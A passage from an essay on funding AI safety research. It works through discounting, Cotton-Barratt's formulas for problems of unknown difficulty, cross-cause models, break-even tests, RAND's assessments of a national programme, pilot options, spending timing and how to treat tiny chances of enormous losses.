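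Much of this comes from a time discount of 20% a year, which makes research ten years away count for 11% of research today. The Center argues that young research fields grow exponentially, so a field that had started a year earlier might now have 20% more researchers. But later work may be worth more if the best safety research needs more advanced models. A funder who cares about an exposed window should doubt any smooth discount, because a student who graduates after a safeguard is due contributes nothing to that safeguard.

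### From research years to risk

A research year measures work done, so a funder still has to estimate how much that work reduces risk. Suppose a grant adds 500 research years of work on a safeguard before the safeguard is due. The safeguard arrives about five weeks sooner if the field already does 5,000 research years of work annually, as in the worked example, but less than four days sooner if the field does 50,000.

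The Center used its own judgement to set the relevance weights, which are meant to reflect how much each topic contributes to safety. Compared with adversarial robustness, it gives research on planted flaws ten times the weight and research on making models averse to seeking power 100 times the weight. It estimates that switching between two plausible views of relevance could change a result by a factor of 1,000. None of the weights it describes is negative, so research that speeds up dangerous capabilities could score no lower than zero.

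The estimates are more reliable for comparing similar programmes. Stipends and student groups both depend on the same discount rate and the same views about topics, so errors in those inputs partly cancel out. They don't cancel out when a foundation compares either programme with malaria nets. A high ratio is also little help in deciding where to put a large sum. At $5,200 each, $10 million would pay for about 1,900 social events, but there are far fewer leading conferences than that. The Center itself expects social events to scale up less well than workshops.

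### Problems of unknown difficulty

Funders rarely know how much work a safeguard needs. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who was then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, worked out what they can still infer. Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* imagines a problem that yields once total spending reaches some unknown amount. If nobody knows even the order of magnitude of that amount, each doubling of total spending is about equally likely to be the one that succeeds:

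chance of success by the time spending reaches z = ln(z/x) ÷ ln(y/x)

Here x is the smallest amount that could plausibly be enough, y is the largest, and ln is the natural logarithm. If x is £1 million and y is £1 billion, every doubling of total spending adds ten percentage points to the chance of success, whether from £1 million to £2 million or from £250 million to £500 million. Economists call this logarithmic returns. Once total spending has doubled, the next pound adds half as much to that chance.

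Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, used this to value an earlier solution. Suppose all funders together are spending R a year when the problem yields. An extra pound spent beforehand brings the solution forward by 1/R years, and if the solution is worth B a year, the pound gains B/R. Averaging over the dates when the solution might come gives, roughly,

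benefit per pound = p × B ÷ (R × ln(y/z))

In this formula, R is current yearly spending, z is total spending so far, and p is the chance of a solution by the time total spending reaches y. For nuclear fusion, Cotton-Barratt guessed that a solution would be worth $1 trillion a year, that the world spends $5 billion a year on the problem, and that there is a 50% chance of success by the time total spending has grown 100-fold. On these guesses, the next dollar would yield about $22 in benefits. As under the energy committee's five-year rule, a funder gets credit only for speeding up the solution, but the formula calculates how much sooner it arrives instead of fixing that by convention.

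Suppose funders spend £200 million a year on a safeguard that would prevent an expected loss of £5 billion a year. If the work has a 50% chance of success by the time total spending has grown tenfold, the next pound yields £5.40. If total spending must grow 1,000-fold to reach the same chance, the next pound yields £1.80. Making the problem 100 times harder therefore cuts the return only to a third, while making the loss 100 times smaller cuts it to a hundredth. A funder should therefore spend more effort estimating the hazard than the difficulty.

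The formula has a serious weakness for safety research because it gives the same value to reaching a solution earlier at any date, even before the dangerous capability exists. If only a third of the chance of success lies after the capability arrives, the £5.40 falls to £1.80 at most. The formula also assumes that other funders don't react to the grant, but Cotton-Barratt notes that a grant might attract more money to a problem or displace some.

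Some evidence suggests that whole fields behave this way. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher observed in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries came at a steady pace while resources grew exponentially, and approvals of new drugs in the United States show a similar pattern. But Cotton-Barratt also cites work by Roland Wagner-Döbler, who found that the number of first-rate contributors to a field rose with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields and with its square root in young ones. If returns follow a square root, doubling the resources lowers the value of the next pound by 29%, compared with 50% under a logarithm. Returns to AI safety, a young field, may therefore be diminishing more slowly than the formula implies.

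Cotton-Barratt derives logarithmic returns for fields that contain many separate problems whose difficulties span several orders of magnitude. The result fails if one discovery matters far more than all the others. That could easily be true of AI safety if a single containment method would remove most of the danger.

Even if the formula holds, its estimates go out of date quickly. Coefficient Giving's commitments to AI safety, security and fieldbuilding grew about sixfold between 2024 and 2026. If spending across the field grew as fast, the next pound is worth a sixth of what it was in 2024, unless the value of a solution has risen. That value has probably risen, because dangerous capabilities are now closer, but nobody knows by how much.

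The inputs can also vary widely when the same person estimates them twice. *Make your own cost-effectiveness Fermi estimates for one-off problems* invited online forum readers to try the formula. Cotton-Barratt's own estimate made research against ageing look slightly less promising than the best health programmes. Cotton-Barratt's earlier estimate, for a conference talk, had been a couple of orders of magnitude higher.

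### Comparing causes under several worldviews

A foundation choosing between AI safety and malaria nets needs a common unit for both, and must decide how to treat moral disagreement. In 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, introduced a tool for this, its cross-cause cost-effectiveness model. *Causes and uncertainty*, the organisation's overview of the accompanying research, warns against placing much confidence in any single estimate of the value of reducing existential risk. It also argues for giving less weight to longer-term estimates, because uncertainty grows with time.

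In 2026 Rethink Priorities launched the Cross-Cause Fund, which uses a newer model to divide donations between specialist funds for global health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risks. For each fund, analysts estimate what the next dollar achieves and how quickly that falls as the budget grows. They record the effects for each combination of six time periods, from the first five years to beyond 500 years, and eight attitudes to risk. The model then scores each fund under 14 worldviews, which are sets of moral and factual assumptions, and combines the scores according to how credible Rethink Priorities finds each worldview.

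The weight given to the far future can decide which fund ranks higher. Suppose a health fund does 100 units of good in the next century, while a safety fund does 10 units in that time and an expected million units after year 500. The health fund scores ten times higher if the far future counts for nothing, but the safety fund scores about ten times higher (1,010 to 100) if the far future counts for a thousandth as much as the present. Rethink Priorities acknowledges that any weight above zero can have this effect. It limits the problem by including some worldviews that ignore the far future, so that distant benefits alone can't direct all the money to the safety fund.

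This is a reasonable way to divide a foundation's budget. It makes the moral assumptions explicit, and donors can enter their own in an online version and see how the allocation changes. But a funder can't use it to learn whether twenty small teams are likely to produce a safeguard. Where data are missing, the analysts use existing research and expert views to estimate what each fund achieves. If they overestimate the safety fund's effect tenfold, that error applies under all 14 worldviews.

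## Break-even tests and staged funding under deep uncertainty

A funder with no reliable forecast of what twenty small teams will achieve can use break-even analysis, which fixes the cost and works out how large an effect would justify it. That effect size is the break-even value. British officials call it a switching value because the funding decision changes at that point.

### Solving for the effect

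In the worked example, the ministry's £10 million had a 5% chance of bringing a safeguard forward by five weeks, at a time when the yearly chance of a £1 trillion loss was 0.5%. The benefit-cost ratio was about 2, so any one of those four guesses could be double the true value and the programme would still cover its cost. If only one guess changes, the programme breaks even at a 2.5% chance of success, 18 days gained, a 0.25% yearly chance of the loss, or a loss of about £495 billion.

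Those margins are narrower than they look, because each one assumes that the other three guesses are right. If all four guesses were 16% lower, the programme would only just break even. The chance of success, for example, would fall from 5% to 4.2%, and few people could estimate it precisely enough to tell those figures apart.

It is more informative to vary two guesses together. The next table keeps the hazard at 0.5% a year and gives the chance of success at which £10 million breaks even:

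| Loss if the harm happens | Safeguard arrives a day sooner | Five weeks sooner | A year sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| £10 billion | cannot break even | cannot break even | 24% |
| £100 billion | cannot break even | 25% | 2.4% |
| £1 trillion | 91% | 2.5% | 0.24% |
| £10 trillion | 9.1% | 0.25% | 0.024% |

Two officials who disagree about the size of the loss may still agree on the decision. If both think the programme has a one in three chance of gaining five weeks, it passes the break-even test for any loss above about £75 billion, so they do not need to settle whether the loss is £200 billion or £2 trillion.

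Covering the cost is a weak test for a foundation that has other uses for the money. If spending on ordinary science would return five times its cost, the break-even chance for a £1 trillion loss and five weeks rises from 2.5% to about 12%.

The ministry can also express the threshold per team. For twenty independent teams to have a 2.5% chance of at least one success, each needs a chance of about one in 800. An expert who has watched hundreds of small research teams can usefully judge whether one in 800 would bring a field's result forward by five weeks, but would struggle to put a value on the whole programme.

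### A $10 billion national programme

Brian Jackson and David Frelinger applied this approach to AI risk in an October 2025 report for RAND, an American non-profit research organisation. They explored the conditions under which the benefits of preventing, limiting and responding to AI harms would justify the costs. They also constructed plausible AI incidents, costing from millions of dollars to billions or more, by analogy with past cyber incidents, accidents and natural disasters.

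In March 2026, the organisation examined a proposed $10 billion investment in *Reality Checking a Major National R&D Investment in AI Trustworthiness, Safety, and Security*. The proposed sum is a thousand times the annual budget of the American government's centre for testing AI systems. That centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, as the Associated Press (2026) reports in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House*.

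A simple calculation gives a feel for what $10 billion has to achieve. Suppose the research takes three years and the benefits then last for ten. At a discount rate of 3%, the programme breaks even if it is worth about $1.3 billion a year. That is 0.004% of American output, which sounds trivial, but whether it is trivial depends on how much damage there is to prevent:

| Yearly cost of AI incidents to the United States | Share the programme must prevent |
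|---|---|
| $2 billion | 64% |
| $5 billion | 26% |
| $50 billion | 2.6% |
| $500 billion | 0.26% |

These rows can be compared with the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, when a faulty update from the security company crashed Windows computers around the world. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) cites estimates of more than $5 billion in losses for American firms and about $13 billion worldwide. Preventing one incident of that size every four years would cover the programme's cost. If AI incidents stay rarer and smaller than that, $10 billion looks hard to justify on avoided damage alone.

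Other benefits could make up the difference. At $10 million per life, saving about 130 lives a year would be enough by itself. The research could also break even through wider adoption, if firms use AI more once they trust it. If AI were adding $300 billion a year to American output, raising that amount by 0.4% would be enough.

But an appraiser who adds these benefits together can easily count the same one twice. If a hospital adopts an AI system because the system makes fewer dangerous mistakes, part of the benefit of adoption is the value of the avoided mistakes. Adoption is also the benefit most likely to be deadweight, meaning it would have happened without the funding, since companies want to sell the product.

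### When accidents are a normal cost

Most of the arguments so far have concerned one enormous loss, but Jackson considers a future with many smaller ones. Jackson draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and are so tightly connected that nobody has time to step in. AI agents work fast and operate inside systems that already had these properties, so Jackson expects "normal AI accidents" to become a routine result of using the technology.

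Jackson describes four hypothetical futures in which advanced AI brings large benefits, but accidents, misuse and social disruption offset them to different degrees. In the mildest, most incidents are small and stay within one firm. In the second, incidents are frequent or large enough to offset most of the benefits. In the third, damage spreads between firms and countries, and the harm slightly exceeds the benefits. In the worst, the harm far exceeds the benefits but stops short of human extinction.

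Jackson then compares a country that gets advanced AI first with a runner-up that gets it later but has 5% lower accident costs. The comparison has no real data behind it, but putting numbers in shows how it works. Give each country benefits of 100 a year and the leader a head start of three years:

| Leader's accident costs per year | Leader's yearly net benefit | Runner-up's yearly net benefit | Runner-up's total overtakes the leader's |
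|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 90.5 | after 543 years |
| 50 | 50 | 52.5 | after 63 years |
| 97 | 3 | 7.85 | after 4.9 years |
| 102 | −2 | 3.1 | from the start |

So a small advantage in managing accidents decides the contest only when costs are close to or above benefits. Jackson acknowledges that the advantage matters less in the milder futures. The last row also assumes that the leader's accidents don't hurt the runner-up during the three-year wait. If they do, the runner-up starts with losses.

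The 5% reduction is an assumption, and the scenarios contain no evidence on what achieving it would cost. A funder can use them as cases for a break-even test. If AI accidents cost Britain £1 billion a year, a £10 million programme that lowered that cost for a single year would have to lower it by 1% to break even, ignoring discounting. If accidents cost £100 billion a year, the programme would have to lower the cost by only 0.01%.

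Most of Jackson's recommendations concern resilience, the ability to withstand accidents and recover from them, rather than safety research. They include backup communications for emergency services, plans for deciding which systems to shut down, and insurance that rewards precaution. In the formula for the value of an earlier safeguard, safety research lowers the hazard and resilience lowers the loss. The two are partial substitutes, because if resilience cuts the loss by a fifth, getting the safeguard sooner is worth a fifth less.

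### What a low threshold leaves open

Break-even analysis can convincingly reject a project, even without a precise model of the risk, when the break-even point is implausibly high. In 2011, John Mueller and Mark Stewart calculated that the increase in American domestic security spending after the attacks of September 2001 would have to stop 1,667 attacks a year like the attempted Times Square car bombing, or more than four a day, to be cost-effective.

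A low threshold is much weaker evidence in a project's favour. A $10 million grant would save as many lives on average as the same money spent on malaria nets if it lowered the chance of human extinction by one in 4.4 million. But a chess club for AI engineers might also lower the risk by that much, through a chance conversation between members, and nobody could prove otherwise. When the stakes are large enough, the threshold is so low that almost no proposal can be ruled out, so the test no longer separates good proposals from bad ones.

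The effect could just as easily be negative, for example if the chance conversation gives somebody an idea that makes models more capable. An official who reasons "surely it does at least that much good" has assumed that the effect is positive, which is usually the point in dispute.

A funder therefore needs independent evidence that a project clears its threshold, such as results from the team's earlier work or outside tests of a prototype. The threshold still helps the funder judge how strong that evidence has to be. If the break-even chance of success is 25%, the funder should want to see a method that already partly works. If it is 0.25%, a plausible mechanism and a competent team may be enough, provided the chance of doing harm is clearly smaller.

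### Testing all the guesses together

A sensitivity test varies the inputs to see whether the decision changes. The simplest kind varies one input at a time. If each of the four guesses in the worked example could be three times too high or too low, varying any one of them gives a ratio between about 0.7 and 6. That suggests a fairly safe investment with a modest downside.

Suppose all four guesses vary at once. Each is equally likely to be too high or too low, has a 90% chance of being within a factor of three, and is independent of the others. If the errors follow a lognormal distribution, the usual choice for errors that multiply, the ratio has a 90% chance of lying between about 0.2 and 18, and the programme has a 30% chance of failing to cover its cost.

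The average ratio is about 4.9, compared with a middle estimate of 2, because errors can raise the ratio by much more than they can lower it. The 5% of cases with the highest ratios supply nearly two-fifths of that average. Reporting the average therefore makes the programme look better, and widening the ranges to allow for more uncertainty raises the average further, so funders should ask for the whole distribution.

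The estimates are also probably not independent. Someone who thinks AI is very dangerous will tend to give high figures for both the hazard and the loss, and perhaps for how much a safety team can do about them. Positively correlated errors widen the range.

Some of this uncertainty is worth paying to reduce. The value of information is the expected improvement in a decision from learning something before making it. Suppose a £10 million programme returns £40 million if its approach works and nothing if it doesn't. It breaks even at a 25% chance of success, so at 20% the ministry would turn it down. If the ministry could learn beforehand whether the approach works, it would fund the programme only in the one case in five where it does, for a net gain of £30 million, so that knowledge is worth up to £6 million. At a 95% chance, the ministry would fund the programme anyway, and the same knowledge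 would be worth only up to £0.5 million, because it would save £10 million in the one case in 20 where the approach fails.

A study is most valuable when the funding decision is close, and has no value if no result would change that decision. For example, if a programme would pass the break-even test at every plausible level of AI risk, a ministry would gain nothing by spending years refining its estimate of that risk.

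The study's value also grows with the amount of money it can redirect. Suppose a better estimate of the hazard lets funders choose projects that do 1% more good, and each pound does £2 of good. The estimate is then worth £200,000 when applied to the ministry's £10 million, and more than £20 million when applied to the whole field, which now spends over £1 billion a year. No small funder has reason to buy the estimate alone, which is an argument for the largest funders to pay for shared forecasts and safety tests and publish the results.

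### A pilot that can be expanded or stopped

A small trial is often the cheapest way to learn whether an approach works. Economists use the term real option for the right to expand, change or stop a project later. The name comes from financial options, which give their owner the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share later. The value of a real option is called its option value.

Take the same programme with a 20% chance of working. Funding it all at once loses £2 million on average. Suppose the ministry can instead spend £1 million on a pilot, look at the result, and then either stop or spend the other £9 million. If four in five workable approaches pass the pilot and one in ten unworkable ones also pass, the calculation is:

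- The approach works and passes 16% of the time (20% × 80%).
- It doesn't work but passes anyway 8% of the time (80% × 10%).
- The ministry therefore expands 24% of the time, at an average cost of £2.16 million (24% × £9 million).
- The average benefit is £6.4 million (16% × £40 million).
- After subtracting the £1 million pilot, the expected gain is £3.24 million.

A proposal that was worth rejecting has become worth starting, although nothing about the research has improved. The gain comes entirely from being able to stop. It depends heavily on the quality of the pilot:

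| Type of pilot | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| Always gives the right answer | £5.2 million |
| Passes 80% of workable approaches and 10% of others | £3.2 million |
| Passes 80% of workable approaches and 40% of others | £1.1 million |
| Passes half of all approaches, whether or not they work | −£1.5 million |

The third row describes a realistic danger in AI safety. In Anthropic's experiment with older Claude models, direct training made no difference in separate audits, but a pilot judged by the team's own benchmark would have passed it. In this example, moving from the third row to the second adds £2.2 million, so it could easily be worth paying outsiders several hundred thousand pounds to design the pilot's test.

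Pilots are a poor choice when the funder is already fairly confident that the approach will work. If it has a 60% chance of working, funding it in full immediately gains £14 million on average, while running the pilot first gains £13.5 million because the pilot sometimes rejects a good approach. This calculation also omits the effect of short grants on recruitment. A good researcher may not leave a secure job for a six-month contract, so the pilot may attract weaker teams than the full programme would.

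The ministry also has to be willing to end the programme, because a pilot has no option value if officials would expand the programme whatever the result. Officials who have announced a programme, hired its staff and praised it in public will find reasons to continue. It therefore helps to write down, before the pilot begins, the result that would end it.

Some options exist only if somebody pays for them early. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, want governments to be able to slow the riskiest automated AI research if it crosses an agreed danger threshold. They aren't certain that slowing it would do more good than harm, but they argue that governments won't have the choice without preparation now, including developing technology to verify what rivals are doing. Training researchers creates a similar option for a funder. A foundation that wants to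 spend ten times as much on containment in 2029 will need people who started learning about it well before then.

### Spending now or waiting

Staging a grant takes time, and there may be little time for safety research. If the year spent on the pilot halves the eventual benefit, the gain falls from £3.2 million to about £40,000, and any longer delay would make the pilot a mistake.

An option also expires if the dangerous capability arrives first and the safeguard has to be in place by then. Suppose there is a 50% chance of this during the pilot year. If it happened, the ministry would lose the benefit but save the £9 million. The expected gain therefore falls to £1.1 million, and it reaches zero when the chance is about 76%.

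Whether the option expires depends on the harm. If a system could cause an irreversible disaster soon after its release, a containment method that comes later may be worthless. With recurring harms such as cyberattacks, exposure begins when the capability arrives, and each week gained then becomes more valuable. A funder should act quickly in both cases, but being late makes the remaining spending pointless only in the first.

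The same considerations apply to a foundation deciding how much of its capital to spend this year. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (2022), by Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer, models that choice. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do most of what people can do. In the model, funders' capital earns a return until they spend it on research or on influence over how companies and governments behave. Research and influence build up as stocks and lose value over time. AGI arrives at an uncertain date, and the chance that it goes well depends on the size of both stocks then.

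In the model, funders have reason to wait because investments earn returns and research becomes outdated, but they also have reason to spend now because AGI may come early. Spending also has diminishing returns within each year, so a funder who saves everything for a final rush will waste much of it. Cook and Corlouer tentatively concluded that funders together should spend at least 5% of their capital each year, and up to 35% on some assumptions. They estimated that actual spending was no more than 3%.

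Those percentages depend on forecasts from 2022, and funding has grown enormously since. Still, the OpenAI Foundation's plan to invest at least $1 billion in a year comes to about 0.6% of its $167 billion stake in OpenAI. The foundation has aims besides safety, and a stake in one company is harder to spend than cash. But a funder who thinks dangerous systems are close would want a good explanation for a gap this large.

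A small funder can use a simpler rule. Waiting a year is worthwhile if

(1 + return) × (1 + learning) × (value of the next pound next year ÷ its value now) × (1 − chance of being too late) > 1

Learning here means the improvement in how well the funder chooses. Suppose the investment return is 5%, there is a 10% chance that the capability arrives within the year and makes the work useless, and total spending on the problem grows by 50%. If returns are logarithmic, as in Cotton-Barratt's formula, that growth makes the next pound worth a third less. Without learning, the product is 1.05 × 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.63, so the funder would have to choose 59% better next year to justify waiting.

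That condition is hard to meet, though cheaper AI labour could help if the funder's grantees gain access to better models than the rest of the field. The condition also explains why it can be sensible for a foundation to hold back a large reserve while a ministry with £10 million spends straight away. The ministry's money will be a smaller share of the total next year, and the ministry may have no budget the year after.

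Jackson argues for patience in a related decision, whether a country should rush to adopt advanced AI. Late adopters can learn from the mistakes of early ones and avoid the cost of racing. But Jackson also expects the worst accidents to spread, so countries that wait may suffer from technology they don't yet use. A government that leaves safety research to others is in a similar position. It can use whatever methods they publish, but it is exposed to the danger while it waits for them.

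One way to avoid guessing the date is to fund work that will be useful whatever happens with AI. Fist and colleagues include this among their criteria, favouring policies that cost little or bring clear benefits even if the feared risks prove unlikely. Jackson's example is stronger biosecurity, which helps against natural disease whether or not AI ever contributes to an attack. But work with wide benefits tends to have other backers already, and some of the most valuable safety research, such as a method for containing a system that tries to escape, is useless unless the danger is real.

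### Tiny chances of enormous losses

The worked example's grant prevents the £1 trillion loss only if the research succeeds and the harm would otherwise have struck during the five weeks gained. The chance of both is about one in 40,000. A ministry that funded a thousand unrelated programmes like it would still have a 97.5% chance of preventing nothing. Even someone who believes that AI is very likely to cause a disaster can think that any one grant has almost no chance of averting it.

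The standard method, expected value, multiplies the loss by its probability, however small. The best defence of this method is that small chances add up. If a thousand grants each lower a risk by one in a million, together they lower it by one in a thousand, and a funder who dismissed each grant as negligible would miss a worthwhile reduction. People accept this reasoning when they wear seatbelts, even though a seatbelt makes no difference on nearly every journey.

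The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson gives a further argument in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022). Suppose a funder can either save 1,000 lives for certain or take a 99% chance of saving vastly more. Taking the chance seems reasonable, and so does repeating the trade, each time giving up one per cent of the remaining probability for a vastly greater number of lives. After a thousand such trades, the chance of success is about one in 23,000. Anyone who rejects this final gamble has to refuse one of the trades along the way, and it is hard to say which.

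The reduction in risk needed to break even shrinks without limit as the assumed number of future people grows. If 8 trillion people might live in the future, a $10 million grant would match the same spending on malaria nets by lowering the risk of extinction by one in 4.4 billion. With 10 quadrillion future people, it would need to lower the risk by only one in 5.5 trillion. Nobody can distinguish such an effect from zero, or from an equally small increase in the risk. Philosophers illustrate the problem with Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger asks for your wallet in return for an astronomical reward. However unlikely you think the stranger is to keep the promise, the stranger can offer a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look worthwhile in expectation.

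Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, proposed a different response in 2011, arguing that a funder shouldn't take speculative estimates literally even if they are unbiased. A funder should begin with a prior, a view of how good grants of this kind usually are, and let an estimate change that view only as far as the estimate is reliable. For quantities that vary by orders of magnitude, a common version works with logarithms:

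adjusted log = prior log + w × (estimated log − prior log), where w = prior variance ÷ (prior variance + error variance)

Suppose the typical grant has a ratio of 1, with a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude. A rough model puts a safety grant's ratio at 1,000, but with a standard error of one and a half orders of magnitude. Then w is 0.1, and the adjusted ratio is 2. A careful trial puts a health programme's ratio at 5, with a standard error of a quarter of an order of magnitude. Then w is 0.8, and the adjusted ratio is 3.6. After adjustment the health programme looks better, even though its original estimate was 1/200 of the safety grant's. These adjusted ratios are medians. The means are closer, at 3.6 for the safety grant and 4.1 for the health programme.

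This adjustment matches how sensible people treat extravagant claims, and it removes the advantage of the least careful analyst. However, the result depends mostly on the choice of prior. If ratios vary by a whole order of magnitude instead of half of one, the safety grant's adjusted ratio is about 8 and it comes out ahead. In energy research, three cheap projects produced most of the savings, which suggests that research returns vary a great deal. A prior drawn from health charities would therefore probably shrink research estimates too much. But work to prevent a disaster that has never happened has no track record on which to base a better prior.

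A third response is to cap extreme stakes. A funder can count no loss as larger than some maximum, ignore probabilities below some minimum, or limit the share of the budget allocated on the basis of extreme stakes. The best argument for a cap is that the calculation is least reliable where it has the most influence on the decision. The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 2009 that under some standard assumptions about uncertain catastrophes, society should be willing to give up an unlimited amount to avoid them. That result is better evidence about the assumptions than about the right budget, and Weitzman himself needed a bound, related to the value of a statistical life, to get a finite answer.

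Caps on losses and minimum probabilities have odd consequences, though. If a life is worth £2 million, then under a cap of £1 trillion the death of everyone in Britain counts as no worse than the death of 500,000 people. The effect of a minimum probability depends on how the funder groups its decisions. Suppose the minimum is one in a million and twenty teams each have a one in two million chance of success. Assessed as separate grants, they are worth nothing, but as a single programme they have a one in 100,000 chance and count in full.

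The worked example's ratio depends on the rule. It is 2 if the estimate is taken literally, and about 1.35 if it is shrunk towards a typical grant's ratio of 1 using the error range from the sensitivity test. It is 0.2 if losses are capped at £100 billion, and zero under the probability floor of one in 10,000 that the French naturalist Buffon suggested in the eighteenth century.

Shrinking seems the most defensible of these for a single grant, because it responds to the quality of the evidence, and a team can improve its score by producing better evidence. A cap is most useful when applied to the budget. A foundation that gives at most a fifth of its money to projects justified by extreme stakes can still rank those projects by expected value, and it loses no more than that fifth if the whole line of argument is wrong. The foundation has to set the share by judging how far to trust the argument,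 because calculations that assume the argument is sound cannot settle that.
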